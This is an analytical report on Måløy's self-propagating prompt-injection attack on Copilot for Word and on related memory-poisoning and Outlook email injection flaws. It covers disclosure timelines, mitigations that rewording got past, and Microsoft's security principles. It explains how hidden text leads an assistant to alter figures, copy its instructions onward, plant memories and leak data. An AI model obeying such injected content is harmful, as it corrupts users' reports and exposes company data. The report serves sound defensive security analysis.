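The demonstration shows every step of the attack working in a commercial product. Hidden text in one document reached the model, Copilot changed the figures and copied the instructions into a new document, and that document had the same effect on a later one without the original. The evidence is strong because Måløy gave Microsoft the exact prompts, videos and steps to reproduce the attack, and Microsoft confirmed the behaviour.

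Måløy's post describes how the hidden instructions would spread through a company as employees reuse affected reports. This scenario follows from the mechanism, but it is an inference, not an observation of an office. Press accounts of his test give neither a success rate nor the number of successive documents he followed. Cohen and colleagues had measured both for Morris II.

Without such numbers, nobody can say whether the carriers would multiply or die out. A confidential memo that nobody uses again would pass the instructions no further, while a quarterly report that ten departments draw on could pass them into ten new documents. The Next Web cites Microsoft's figure of more than 30 million paid Copilot seats, but that doesn't measure how many people use Copilot to write new reports from old ones. A company's templates and standard reports are probably the most dangerous places for hidden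 instructions because people reuse them so often.

The success rate in real use could also be lower than in a test. Måløy could adjust his instructions until they worked with the tasks he was trying. An attacker who plants a market analysis on a website has to write instructions that work with strangers' requests and source files he has never seen. But an attacker can plant many documents and needs only one to succeed.

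Smith noted at the end of July 2026 that Måløy's report contained no evidence of attacks on real organisations. That is only weak evidence that none had occurred. Conventional malware tends to leave traces that security software can find, whereas a halved revenue figure looks like an employee's mistake, and a company that corrected it might never search the file for hidden text. Still, the published evidence shows only that the attack worked for a researcher.

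Måløy published while the attack still worked, but withheld his prompts. He describes this as disclosing the class of attack instead of the payload. He argues that organisations cannot reduce their exposure to a risk they have never heard of, and that secrecy would have left them uninformed "while providing no additional protection." That last claim is slightly too strong, because secrecy does protect people until an attacker has the same idea. By July 2026, though, secrecy offered little protection, because the Morris II paper had been public for more than two years and hidden text in documents was so familiar that job applicants were using it. Someone repeating the attack would still have had to find wording that worked, but Måløy found this comparatively easy as Microsoft changed Copilot during the spring and summer.

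## Microsoft's two fixes for the Word case, and why the problem remained

Måløy reported the Word attack to the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC). He told Microsoft he would publish after 90 days, and two extensions lengthened this to 144 days. In that time Microsoft released two mitigations. Each blocked the prompts he had reported, but both times the attack worked again once he changed the wording.

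### From report to disclosure

The dates below come from the timeline that Måløy published with his findings.

| Date (2026) | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| March 6 | 0 | Måløy reports the attack |
| March 9 | 3 | MSRC opens a case |
| March 31 | 25 | Microsoft confirms the behaviour and starts work on mitigations |
| April 3 | 28 | Microsoft releases the first mitigation, a new "Edit with Copilot" experience |
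| April 9 | 34 | Måløy finds that his original wording no longer works but that changed wording does |
| April 10 | 35 | MSRC opens a second case |
| June 8 | 94 | At Microsoft's request, Måløy moves disclosure to July 15 |
| July 14 | 130 | Microsoft releases the second mitigation, an upgrade of the underlying model to GPT-5.5 |
| July 15 | 131 | Måløy reproduces the attack, including the copying, on GPT-5.6 |
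| July 28 | 144 | Måløy publishes |

The first mitigation came three days after Microsoft confirmed the behaviour. That is very little time to redesign an editing feature, so Microsoft had presumably been building the new version already. The second case took 95 days, and its mitigation went live the day before Måløy was due to publish. He tested it on the planned publication date, and the attack worked. According to TechRadar, he then offered Microsoft another two weeks to try again, and he could still reproduce the attack on the day he published.

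### One prompt or every prompt

A fix can close one reported flaw or the whole class it belongs to. Suppose a program sets aside memory for a 50-character name but never checks the length, and a researcher shows that a particular 200-character name crashes it. If the programmer blocked only that name, the researcher's demonstration would fail, but another 200-character name would still crash the program. Rejecting every name longer than 50 characters would prevent all crashes like this.

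For Copilot, an instance is a particular hidden passage that works on a particular version of the product. The class includes every passage in a source document that could make Copilot change a draft and copy the passage into it. Måløy says his original report described both the class and the prompt. He acknowledges that Microsoft's fixes "raised the bar" because he could not simply reuse his old prompts, but he argues that changing a prompt leaves the underlying vulnerability unchanged.

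The mitigations may have stopped many other prompts besides his. No test could show that they stopped all of them, because an instruction can be phrased in endlessly many ways, and a single prompt that works is enough to show that this kind of attack is still possible. By contrast, the programmer in the example can read her length check and see that it covers every name.

Microsoft hasn't said publicly which part of the new editing experience stopped the original prompt. It could have been a filter, a change to the system prompt or a different way of assembling the context. Any of these could explain why, on April 9, one wording failed and another worked.

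The July mitigation replaced the model. A newer model may resist injections better, particularly if its developer trained it to, but it still receives instructions and source material in one sequence. Greater ability can also help the attacker. *The Promptware Kill Chain* describes a stage in which an injection gets the assistant to reveal what data and services it can reach, and notes that this stage depends entirely on the model's ability to reason about its context. The Word attack also needs a model that can make the attacker's additions while completing the user's report, which a weaker model might fail to do.

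The mitigation was an upgrade to GPT-5.5, but Måløy's July 15 test used GPT-5.6. The attack's success on a newer model is at least as worrying, but it is not direct evidence about GPT-5.5. In OpenAI's simulations, published in September, an agent running on GPT-5.5 copied injected instructions into Slack messages. The agent worked in a different setting from Copilot, with different safeguards, but its behaviour shows that GPT-5.5 does not reliably refuse to copy such instructions.

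In a post about companies that try to plant recommendations for their own products in assistants' memory, Microsoft similarly says that in multiple cases "previously reported behaviors could no longer be reproduced." This is some evidence of progress, but Måløy's original prompt also no longer worked on April 9, and he got the attack working again that same day.

### Asking a model to judge what it reads

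CyberInsider's *Microsoft Copilot for Word vulnerable to self propagating worm like attack* (2026) summarises Måløy as concluding that no single security patch can fully solve the problem in current systems. He argues that "the content being inspected participates in the act of inspection." A model has to read a passage to decide whether it is an attack, and reading it brings the passage into the model's context, where it affects everything the model writes next, including that decision.

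The Next Web quotes him comparing the model to an interpreter, a program that reads and carries out another program's instructions. He says relying on the model to catch an attack is like having an interpreter run an untrusted program to find out whether it is safe. Adding a second model to check the text first doesn't solve the problem, because the second model has to read the text too. Adding a third model to check the second would only repeat the problem.

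The argument is right that nobody can get a guarantee this way, but a model's verdict on a passage may still be useful. The passage has to influence the verdict for the verdict to be of any use. The attacker needs that influence to make the model call a malicious passage harmless, and most malicious passages may not have that effect.

The comparison with an interpreter is also less damning than it sounds, because security analysts do run untrusted programs to see whether they are safe. They use a sandbox, an isolated computer where the program can do no harm. A second model can be isolated in a similar way. If it has no access to the employee's report, and the surrounding software accepts only "safe" or "unsafe" from it, an injected instruction might trick it into answering "safe" but couldn't use it to halve her revenue figures. However, sandboxes can miss some malware that stays harmless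 during analysis and does its damage later. A hidden passage could likewise get past the second model and then take effect in Copilot.

To succeed, the attacker would therefore need a passage that both gets past the detector and makes the assistant obey:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{detector misses}) \times P(\text{assistant obeys} \mid \text{detector misses})$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the assistant would obey 40% of injected instructions without a detector, and that the detector misses 5%. If the two failures are independent, 2% of attacks succeed. They are probably related, especially if the same model does both jobs, because the detector could miss a passage that reads like a normal part of a report, and the assistant could obey it for the same reason. If the assistant obeys 90% of the passages that the detector misses, 4.5% of attacks succeed. That is still far below 40%, so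 the detector is well worth having.

These averages matter less against a patient attacker. Anyone can buy a Copilot subscription, so an attacker can test different wordings on his own account and send out only one that works. The failed attempts never reach his victims' defences. Måløy was in a similar position, and he got past the first mitigation within six days of its going live and the second within one day. However, an attacker's failed attempts on Copilot do go through Microsoft's servers, where the company could look for them.

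iTnews reports that Måløy also argues that a detector able to recognise such a sophisticated threat has to be roughly as capable as the model it protects, so putting one in front of Copilot only moves the problem to the detector. This is plausible for a detector that has to work out the purpose of a passage, but some signs of an attack can be found without doing that. The Virtual Donkey, the detector built for Morris II, looks for copied text without using a language model. Ordinary code could also check a Word file for text that a reader can't see, before Copilot discards the colours and font sizes.

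Code of this kind does not treat the passage as an instruction, so an attacker cannot tell it to give a different answer. It can still make mistakes. The Virtual Donkey did noticeably worse on a different person's mail, and a check for hidden text would catch only the hiding methods its programmers had anticipated, while also flagging templates and other harmless files. Either check would make the attack harder but would not prevent every attack of this kind.

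### Microsoft's statement

Microsoft replied to the disclosure in a statement to The Register, which TechRadar also quotes. It said, "We have addressed the findings reported by the researcher," and thanked him for working with it. Måløy had written that the attack remained exploitable. Both statements are true if "findings" means only the prompts he submitted, which Microsoft had blocked. But Måløy says his first report also included the class of attack, which Microsoft had not fixed. A customer who read only the first sentence of the reply could easily conclude that the problem was over.

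The rest of the statement is more careful. Microsoft says that for "this class of risk" it relies on defence in depth, with safeguards that block malicious instructions at several points and help keep the assistant on the user's task. It says it is continuously strengthening them but gives no date for a complete fix. In its criteria for Windows, Microsoft uses the same term for features that make attacks harder without promising to stop them, which also describes Copilot's safeguards well. Combining several imperfect safeguards can be sensible, but it only lowers the customer's risk, and Microsoft doesn't say in the statement by how much.

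Microsoft also tells customers to update their software, combine several kinds of protection, be wary of files from unknown sources, and check AI-written text before relying on it or sharing it. Updates help only once Microsoft releases an effective fix, and Måløy wrote at publication that nothing customers could do themselves would fully solve the problem.

The advice about unknown sources leaves out much of the danger. In Måløy's example, the employee downloads the market analysis from a website she knows and trusts. Måløy's own advice covers the analysis because it applies to all outside documents, but neither piece of advice covers the report she then shares inside the company.

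### Reviewing what nobody can see

Once the user has made hidden text visible, for example by exporting the document as plain text, she has an advantage over the model. Even if she doesn't know how a language model works, a paragraph telling an AI assistant to change the company's figures looks odd to her in a market analysis, and she won't follow the instruction.

Using that advantage takes time, because she has to convert each file and read all of it, and she can do this in advance only for files she picks herself. If she asked Copilot whether a file contains hidden instructions to save time, she would put the file into the model's context, which is how the attack starts, and the answer would be open to the influence that Måløy describes.

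Smith recommends comparing the names, dates, totals, conclusions and links in the finished report with the sources, not just checking that the text sounds plausible. This is good advice even without an attack, since Copilot can also make ordinary mistakes, but the comparison wouldn't catch a hidden copy of the instructions.

CyberInsider recommends focusing on important changes in sensitive documents, such as financial reports and contracts. That is more realistic than checking everything equally carefully, but a routine memo that nobody thought worth checking can carry the injection just as easily. The Next Web says that treating every document as untrusted and checking everything Copilot touches is close to doing the work yourself.

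Some of Smith's other suggestions rely less on someone spotting the problem by eye. He advises companies to store approved source material separately from incoming files, to ask their Microsoft 365 administrator how Copilot automatically chooses sources for sensitive tasks, and to avoid broad requests that let Copilot draw on uncontrolled documents for important reports. An employee who names three approved files gives an attacker fewer ways in than one who asks Copilot to find whatever is relevant. The separate store works only as long as nobody adds Copilot-written reports to it without checking them for injected instructions, and someone is likely to add a report once its figures have passed review.

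### Publishing without a fix

Researchers usually give a company time to repair a flaw before they describe it in public, and Måløy had done so with earlier flaws in Copilot's memory and Outlook. He published the Word attack while it still worked. He says he weighed that decision carefully, and that the agreed period had ended with no robust mitigation available for this class of attack.

A fixed deadline makes most sense when the company can finish a repair by working faster, but Microsoft had no complete repair to finish. More time would probably have produced another improvement like the first two, and Måløy might have waited years for a fix that stopped this whole class of attack. Microsoft used the 54 extra days to release the model upgrade, but after the July 15 test, Måløy had little reason to expect more from a third extension.

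Disclosure also had drawbacks. Attackers learned that a widely used product was still vulnerable after two rounds of fixes, and customers got a warning without a complete remedy, which is less useful than a notice to install a patch. Even so, a company that knew about the attack could keep outside files away from Copilot when preparing its accounts, or have someone check the figures independently. Måløy's decision to disclose seems reasonable, given the two extensions and the prompts he withheld.

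### Status after July 2026

The attack still worked in the latest published test, Måløy's own from the end of July 2026. Willison (2026) wrote on July 29 that there was "(unsurprisingly)" no mitigation for the full class of attacks. Coverage in August reported no new test or later fix. iTnews gives a number in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, for Måløy's Outlook findings (CVE-2026-55145) but none for the Word attack. An administrator who tracks Microsoft's fixes by CVE number could therefore miss the Word case.

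Microsoft says it keeps strengthening Copilot's safeguards, so the prompts that worked in July may well have stopped working by December 2026. Retesting them could confirm that, but it wouldn't show whether reworded prompts still worked.

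## Copilot's memory and Outlook email: related flaws that were fixed

Måløy had earlier reported two related flaws in Copilot, both of which were fixed. Part 1 of his series, from June 2026, describes how a web page could plant an entry in Copilot's long-term memory. Part 2 describes how emails from outside a company could influence Copilot in Outlook. Both attacks used indirect prompt injection, as the Word attack did, but Måløy writes that the Word attack was still exploitable when he published it.

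### A web page that left a memory behind

Security researchers use the term memory poisoning for an attack in which an outsider plants an entry in an assistant's memory. In CyberWire's *The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast* (2026), Giorgio Severi defines it as "a deliberate corruption of the persistent state of an AI agent". The planted text works because the assistant keeps putting it back into the context, and the model does not change.

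iTnews reports that in Måløy's case, a malicious web page could make the "Summarise with Copilot" feature save a memory the user had not requested. The memory persisted across the victim's web and work sessions until somebody deleted it by hand. Suppose an employee asks for a summary of an article about office furniture, and the page gets Copilot to record that she prefers one manufacturer. When she asks Copilot to compare suppliers a month later, the comparison favours that manufacturer.

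The entry did not spread to other people's assistants, but the employee's reports could still pass the bias on to her colleagues. Deleting the entry would not correct a comparison she had already shared.

Microsoft rolled out its fix to every customer organisation, and customers did not have to do anything. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, researchers have demonstrated memory poisoning against ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as well as Microsoft 365 Copilot.

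### Businesses that ask assistants to remember them

By the time Måløy published Part 1, ordinary companies were already trying something similar for advertising. In February 2026, Microsoft published a study of AI assistant links that its security researchers had found in 60 days of email traffic. The links, typically placed behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a website, open an assistant with a request already filled in. The visitor gets a summary, but the request also includes an instruction to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend.

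The researchers found about 50 different such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to free, ready-made tools promoted as a way to get AI systems to cite a website more often. Microsoft illustrates the danger with an imaginary finance chief who clicks such a button on a blog and, weeks later, commits millions to the cloud provider her assistant recommends.

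These are counts of attempts, and Microsoft doesn't say how many people's assistants saved an entry. It says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. The count of companies is probably too low, since a button on a website would appear in the data only if someone had emailed the link. Still, the study is the best evidence that people outside research laboratories want to plant such entries. A company that gains a small advantage in thousands of recommendations has a lasting motive, and it may not think of itself as an attacker.

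Unlike Måløy's web page, which put the instruction in material that Copilot was reading, a promotional link puts it in the user's own message. She didn't write the instruction and probably didn't read it, but a safeguard that separates the user's request from outside content would wrongly classify it as part of her request.

### Checks on what Copilot remembers

Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (June 22, 2026) describes how the company protects memory in Microsoft 365. It credits three researchers whose reports informed the guidance: Måløy, Gal Zror and Johann Rehberger, whom it names as the first finder.

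Its main example is a hypothetical delayed attack. A user opens a shared document that contains hidden instructions, and the assistant does nothing unusual. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions, and the assistant changes its memory. If the user notices the new entry, she will probably look for the cause in that day's conversation, where she won't find it.

Microsoft applies two checks when Copilot saves a memory. Classifiers scan the text for injections and strip out what they find. A second check, called Task Adherence, compares the attempted save with what the user appears to want. Copilot also records each change to memory in the organisation's audit log, so security staff can search for unexpected changes and compare them with other events. Microsoft aims to trace a memory from the source Copilot read, through the decision to save it, to its effect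 on later answers.

Both checks judge text or intentions, so they are best understood as probabilistic controls. Microsoft says it designed Task Adherence to run on every "explicit" memory write, which leaves open how it handles what Copilot infers about a user without being specifically told to save it.

The guidance goes further in its design principles, which Microsoft presents as its future direction. Before saving a memory, a system should establish where it came from and that the user intended it. Deterministic systems outside the model should control access to memory. The assistant should reassess a memory each time it retrieves it, because an entry that was harmless when saved may since have become outdated or been tampered with. Users should be able to see, edit and delete what the assistant remembers. That is practical for a list of short entries, but much less so for a company's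 whole document archive.

### What outside emails did in Outlook

In Måløy's second case, according to iTnews, hidden instructions in an external email could change appointment times in Copilot's daily summary or insert internal material into a reply addressed to the attacker. They could also give Copilot a made-up result from a software tool, which led it to report that the organisation was under cyberattack. This last attack fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that a model may judge what a passage is by its style rather than its markers.

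The leaked material is the most serious of the three. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* uses Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an assistant that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Copilot meets the first two conditions by default. A reply to the attacker meets the third, but the user still has to send it and might notice the extra paragraph.

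The email itself persisted in the mailbox, where Copilot could read it again, but the demonstrated harms did not depend on a new memory or on further copies. Deleting the email would remove the instructions but could not bring back anything the user had already sent.

Microsoft's *CVE-2026-55145 Outlook Copilot Tampering Vulnerability*, an advisory dated July 14, 2026, gives the flaw a severity of 6.3 out of 10. It rates the possible loss of confidentiality as high and the possible damage to data accuracy as low. Microsoft recorded no attacks on customers. It filed the flaw under command injection, a category for programs that fail to neutralise "special elements" in their input, which fits instructions written in plain English awkwardly.

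Unlike the memory fix, this one requires customers to turn on external sender tagging in Exchange, Microsoft's email service. Microsoft's mitigations need this tagging to identify untrusted messages and isolate them before Copilot receives the content. A company that reads only "official fix" in the advisory may miss this step and remain exposed.

### What the external-sender flag records

The flag was originally meant to warn people. Microsoft's *Native external sender callouts on email in Outlook* (2021) introduced an "External" label for messages from outside the organisation, to help readers recognise spam and phishing. The label relies on a property called IsExternalSender, which the feature adds to the message. The property is separate from the subject and body, so an attacker can't remove it by writing something in the email.

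That makes it a genuine provenance signal, but a small one. It answers a single yes-or-no question about the sender, and some messages never get it:

- O365Reports notes that tagging is off by default. An administrator has to enable it for the whole tenant, and the label can take 24 to 48 hours to appear.
- Messages that are already in the inbox do not get the label afterwards, according to Tenable's *6.2.3 (L1) Ensure email from external senders is identified*. A malicious email from the previous week would stay unmarked.
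- Administrators can exempt senders and whole domains, and Microsoft's *Get-ExternalInOutlook* confirms that their messages then carry no mark. A company that exempts a regular supplier to spare its staff the warnings has presumably also taken the supplier's mail out of the Copilot safeguard. If an attacker takes over the supplier's account, that matters.

A larger limitation is that the flag describes the sender, not the text. If a salesman forwards an outside email to the finance department, finance receives a message from a colleague that contains the outsider's words. Before 2021, many companies marked outside mail with a tag in the subject line. The tag stayed in replies and forwards, which Microsoft listed as a drawback because it confused people once a conversation had become internal. For an assistant, the leftover tag would be useful, because the outsider's text is still there.

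The advisory is also vague about what happens to a flagged message. Microsoft says only that its mitigations "isolate and safely process" the content. Reading the flag is deterministic, but if the processing relies on a classifier, the safeguard as a whole is still probabilistic.

In a notice to administrators, Microsoft describes a stricter policy that stops Copilot from citing, summarising or otherwise drawing on emails from external or untrusted domains. Microsoft's *Controls for XPIA risk from external emails in Copilot Chat* (2025) described this kind of exclusion as "deterministic protection" against attacks from unfamiliar domains. If an email really comes from an address that the policy covers, it can't influence Copilot, whatever its wording. But the policy makes Copilot much less useful to anyone who deals with customers, because Copilot can no longer summarise their complaints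 or help to answer their questions.

Events since July suggest that outside email is still a problem. On December 3, 2026, Cato AI Labs disclosed ReLeak, three attacks in which an unread email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data the next time the user asked it for something. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) dates Microsoft's patches to September 17, November 11 and November 15, all after the Outlook advisory. Cato knew of no victims. How much this counts against the July mitigation depends on whether the researchers' test accounts had external tagging switched on. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, writes that all three attacks began with an email carrying hidden instructions and differed in how they got the data out. Patches that blocked only those ways of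 getting data out would still let attackers send Copilot hidden instructions by email.

### Why memory is easier to guard than documents

A likely reason for the different outcomes is that injected text may reach the model through a web page, a shared file or a link, but it becomes a memory only if Copilot carries out the operation that saves one. Microsoft runs that operation, so it can add a check there, log every use, and change the check for all its customers at once. The check can also be strict, since hardly anyone needs Copilot to save memories on instructions from a web page. Copilot could refuse to save anything while it summarises a page, or ask the user first.

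Documents have no equivalent, because an employee can save a report under another name, paste half of it into an email, or open it in a program that Microsoft doesn't make. Copilot is also supposed to carry text from source files into new reports, so a rule against doing so would remove the feature.

The three outcomes match this explanation. Microsoft fixed the memory flaw for everyone. Email also arrives through a single service, which can mark it on arrival, and that fix works if the customer turns on marking. Two rounds of mitigation failed for Word. But these are only three cases from one researcher, and a fix may be less secure than it looks, as the first Word mitigation was. The memory fix would also have to work against reworded prompts before anyone could say that it blocks the whole class of attacks.

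Other cases suggest that attackers have more than one way in. In August 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, a set of flaws in the consumer version of Copilot. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that these included persistent memory poisoning and that Microsoft patched them on its own servers. According to PointGuard AI's *CoSnitch Makes Copilot Leak Data and Remember Attackers (CVE-2026-24301)*, ending a victim's sessions, a standard response to a hijacked account, did not necessarily remove the stored instructions. The flaws show that a similar weakness existed in another Copilot product. They are not evidence that Microsoft's later memory fix failed, because Varonis had reported them in December 2025, before that fix.

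Collab365's *Outlook now keeps two separate sets of instructions* explains that Outlook's preferences for drafting emails are stored separately from Copilot's general memory, and that the two do not share data. Each store may need its own check. Microsoft can list its stores and guard each of them, which nobody can do for every copy of a report.

The promotional links expose a different weakness. Task Adherence checks for actions that don't fit what the user wants, but here the message in the user's name contains an instruction to remember the company. The check could therefore work as intended and still pass the request. For the check to catch it, the software that opens the link would have to record that a website supplied the words and pass that record along with the request.

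## Microsoft's position that prompting alone cannot enforce security

In its article on the Word attack, The Next Web criticized Microsoft by quoting the company's June 2026 statement that "prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary." The sentence comes from *Guarding AI memory*, where Microsoft uses it to explain the second of five design principles. That principle is about who can reach an assistant's memory, not about Word, so the quotation proves less about Word than it seems to. But Microsoft had been making similar statements about AI systems in general since 2024, and several of them apply to Copilot for Word.

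### What a prompt can't enforce

With the second principle, headed "Enforce boundaries outside the model", Microsoft aims to stop sensitive memories from leaking between users, agents or customer organisations.

Suppose Ana and Ben use the same assistant, and it remembers that Ana is looking for another job. A developer could load everyone's memories into the context and add a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to use only those of the person it is talking to. This would work most of the time. But Ana's memories would be in the context whenever Ben typed something, and only the model's tendency to follow the system prompt would keep them from him. Alternatively, the software could identify Ben from his login and give the model only the memories stored under his account. Ben then couldn't talk the assistant into revealing Ana's plans, because the model would never have received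 them.

The first design uses a prompt for authorisation (deciding who may see or do what). A prompt makes some outputs more likely than others, but it can't block an unlikely output if the model produces one.

Prompts are still useful. In its 2025 account of its defences, Microsoft calls carefully written system prompts best practice and cites research showing that they make injections less likely to succeed. The developer in the second design would want one, perhaps to tell the assistant not to mention Ben's back operation when it drafts a message to his whole department. An access rule would handle this badly, because Ben is allowed to see his own medical history and will sometimes want to write about it.

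### Statements from 2024 to 2026

In March 2024, Fortune (2024) quoted Sarah Bird, who leads responsible AI products at Microsoft, saying "you can't rely on the model alone." She was discussing jailbreaks, in which users persuade a chatbot to break its rules, and called them an inherent weakness of the technology.

The 2025 account applied the same reasoning to indirect injection. Microsoft wrote that it does not rely on blocking every injection, and that it tries to design systems so that a successful one does not harm customers. One example is a flaw, reported by Johann Rehberger, that let injected instructions leak data through images an assistant displayed. Microsoft blocked this leak in code, so an injection could still manipulate the model but could no longer extract data through images.

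Microsoft compares this approach to features such as Data Execution Prevention, which stop many memory bugs from becoming working attacks. The comparison is apt, though customers may not welcome it, because Microsoft lists Data Execution Prevention among the features whose bypasses it does not promise to fix.

In February, Microsoft (2026) published advice on OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines. Microsoft told companies to assume that an agent that can browse outside content and install extensions will eventually process malicious input, and to prioritize containment and recovery rather than rely on prevention alone.

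Microsoft (2026) stated this position most bluntly on May 7, when it wrote that "your LLM is not a security boundary." It was discussing two flaws that its researchers had found in Semantic Kernel, its open-source toolkit for building agents. Either flaw could let an attacker use injected text to run code on the computer that hosted the agent. Microsoft argues that the model had worked as designed, by turning a request in English into a tool call, and that the fault lay in the software that trusted the call. It concludes that developers should treat any value the model can influence as if an attacker had supplied it.

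One of the flaws existed because someone had accidentally put a file-writing function on the list of tools the model could call. Microsoft removed the function from the list, so the software can't run it even if the model tries to call it. A line in the system prompt forbidding the function would have left it available to anyone whose injection overrode that line.

The other flaw shows that a control can fail even when it sits outside the model. Semantic Kernel already had ordinary code that checked for forbidden operations, but its list of them was incomplete, and the researchers got past the check. The repaired version permits only operations on a list of safe ones and adds further restrictions.

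Two weeks later, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) argued that most agents rely on either a defensive system prompt or a home-made allowlist, that neither is deterministic, and that both "fail silently". The post is right that a prompt is not deterministic, but a list of permitted actions checked in code gives the same answer every time. The list's weakness is that it may permit the wrong actions. The post was introducing FIDES, Microsoft's system for labelling data by how far its source can be trusted, which may explain why it criticized the alternatives so strongly.

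### When every action has permission

A Microsoft post of June 30 describes a hypothetical case that access control would not catch. Financial analysts use an agent to check suppliers' invoices, and an outside firm provides one of the agent's tools. Someone at that firm changes the description that tells agents how to use the tool. When an analyst next asks a routine question, the agent sends the firm a summary of unpaid invoices along with its query. The analyst had permission to see the invoices, the company had approved the tool, and the agent often sent it queries, so no permission check fails.

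Microsoft says the agent can't distinguish its owner's instructions from those a supplier has inserted. It recommends "least agency, not just least privilege", which means limiting how much an agent may do on its own as well as what it can access. The post also recommends having a person approve important actions, having software inspect the data the agent sends out, and using Prompt Shields, a classifier that scans for injections.

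The invoice example is closer to the Word attack than the memory principle is. Copilot had permission to read the market analysis, and the employee had asked it to write the report.

### Treating the model as an insider

By October 2026 Microsoft's concern had widened from injected text to the model itself. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), wrote that the controls over what a model can access and do "must sit outside the model." He traces this to a 1970s rule of information security that whatever enforces a program's permissions must be out of that program's reach. He proposes that companies treat a model like a powerful employee, who may mean no harm but can make mistakes or fall under someone else's influence. He also says an authorised person should always be able to stop the model mid-task.

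In *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026), published nine days later, Microsoft announced products to go with the argument. *Microsoft expands Project Perception to police AI agents* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the system finds the agents running in a company and gives each an identity, a container and a set of permissions. It then estimates the risk of what an agent is trying to do at that moment. As the risk rises, other AI agents, called Guardian Agents, can stop the agent from making changes, call in a person or shut the agent down, according to *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* (Bishop, 2026). Microsoft is also building containment into Windows, where it says agents should be able to do useful work without the full authority of the user's session.

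Other security bodies hold similar views. In December 2025, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was perhaps more pessimistic than Microsoft, doubting that prompt injection would ever be fixed as completely as SQL injection. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) points companies deploying agents towards deterministic controls in the surrounding infrastructure, such as sandboxes, while model developers keep working on defences against injection. The Forum's support carries less weight than the Centre's because Microsoft helped to found the Forum.

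### Which injections count as vulnerabilities

Microsoft rates reported flaws in AI systems on a published scale, the AI bug bar, and rates prompt injections by their result. An injection is Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. It is Important if the user has to do something first, such as clicking a link. The bug bar separately lists a third result, influencing or manipulating the generated output.

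In its 2025 account, Microsoft calls an injection a vulnerability only when it damages someone's security. A supplier's price list might contain an injection that turns the headings in an employee's document green, but nobody would expect a security update to fix it.

Under the bug bar, getting a service to reveal its system prompt is also not a vulnerability. This follows from Microsoft's wider position that a prompt can't enforce security. Developers therefore shouldn't keep passwords or access rules in the prompt, and revealing it shouldn't expose anything important.

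The Word attack is hard to place on this scale. In the published demonstration, no data left the company and Copilot did little except write the document the user had asked for, which suggests the third result. But when Copilot revises an existing report, it changes figures the attacker had no permission to edit, which could reasonably count as a privileged action on the user's behalf. Microsoft has a separate category for false or misleading content, but it covers attempts to deceive the public and has no severity ratings.

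The bug bar also doesn't list copying among the results of prompt injection. An injection that spoils one summary and one that spreads to ten departments' reports could both count as influence on the output, though the second does far more harm. Microsoft treats the scale as a guideline, takes ease of exploitation into account and reserves the right to classify flaws that the scale doesn't cover. It opened two cases for Måløy's Word reports. Still, the emphasis on stolen data may help explain why the Outlook flaw, which could leak internal material, has a CVE number while press coverage mentions none for Word.

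### Whether Copilot follows the principle

Critics argue that Microsoft states the principle but relies on models anyway. The Next Web writes that the company's "own answer to AI security has largely been more AI." The second Word mitigation, an upgrade to GPT-5.5, fits that description. Måløy mocked the idea of setting one model to watch another as "LLMs all the way down", and Nadella later made nearly the same objection, nine days before the Guardian Agents arrived. He supports using models to test each other, but warns that a company can end up with one opaque model watching another, which he calls "nested black boxes".

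Microsoft also fell short of an earlier commitment. In 2025 it said that when it handles a reported flaw, it looks beyond the specific issue to protect against "the general class of issues, including variants". Måløy's reworded prompts were such variants, and they worked after both mitigations. In his essay, Nadella asks for disclosure of which controls failed whenever an AI system fails or an attacker compromises it. Microsoft hasn't published this information for Word, though it may not regard a researcher's test as an incident of this kind.

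Microsoft's reply is defence in depth. If no prompt or filter is reliable, it makes sense to use several and to limit the damage when they all fail. Microsoft never promised that every layer would be deterministic. In 2025 it said deterministic defences were preferable but not always possible. Copilot does have some firm limits. It can't open files that the user can't open, and customers can set rules that stop it from summarising files with certain sensitivity labels. Microsoft presents the June principles as "where we're headed", so it was not breaking a promise if a product didn't meet them in July.

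Guardian Agents are consistent with the principle that prompting alone cannot enforce security if they can only add restrictions. Suppose an agent has permission to read invoices but not to pay them. If a guardian can only block further actions, an attacker who fools both agents still can't make a payment. But if the guardian could also grant payment rights when a request looked safe, the attacker might get a payment through by fooling a model. Lagonsin reports that Microsoft expects companies to adjust agents' permissions continuously, so a customer should ask whether the software can loosen permissions as well as tighten them.

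Layered defence therefore depends on the protections that remain after every model and filter has failed. Copilot may save a false entry to its memory, but the entry stays in one user's store. In Outlook, a reply containing company secrets remains a draft until the user sends it. In Word, permissions don't help because Copilot has to read the source and write the report anyway, and blocking suspicious links doesn't help because the attack doesn't need one. The only remaining check is the employee, who can keep or discard the draft, but she can't see the instructions in it and the figures still add up.

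So the reply is persuasive for stolen data and unwanted actions, but much weaker for Word, where the harm is in the text the user requested. Microsoft could add some firm rules even there. For example, ordinary code could refuse to save any Copilot text whose colour matches the page. That would block one way of hiding the copied instructions, but it wouldn't stop the revenue figures from being halved. To protect the figures, the code would need a specification of which parts of the report the market analysis was supposed to influence, and the employee didn't provide one when she attached it.

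## How defences inside the prompt and input filters have held up

Because firm rules can do little about the text of a report, an assistant like Copilot for Word has to rely mostly on probabilistic controls. The application can mark outside text before the model reads it, a filter can block text that looks suspicious, and the developer can train the model to ignore injected instructions. Each method has scored well against attacks that researchers collected in advance, but much worse against attackers who can keep trying.

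### Marking the untrusted text

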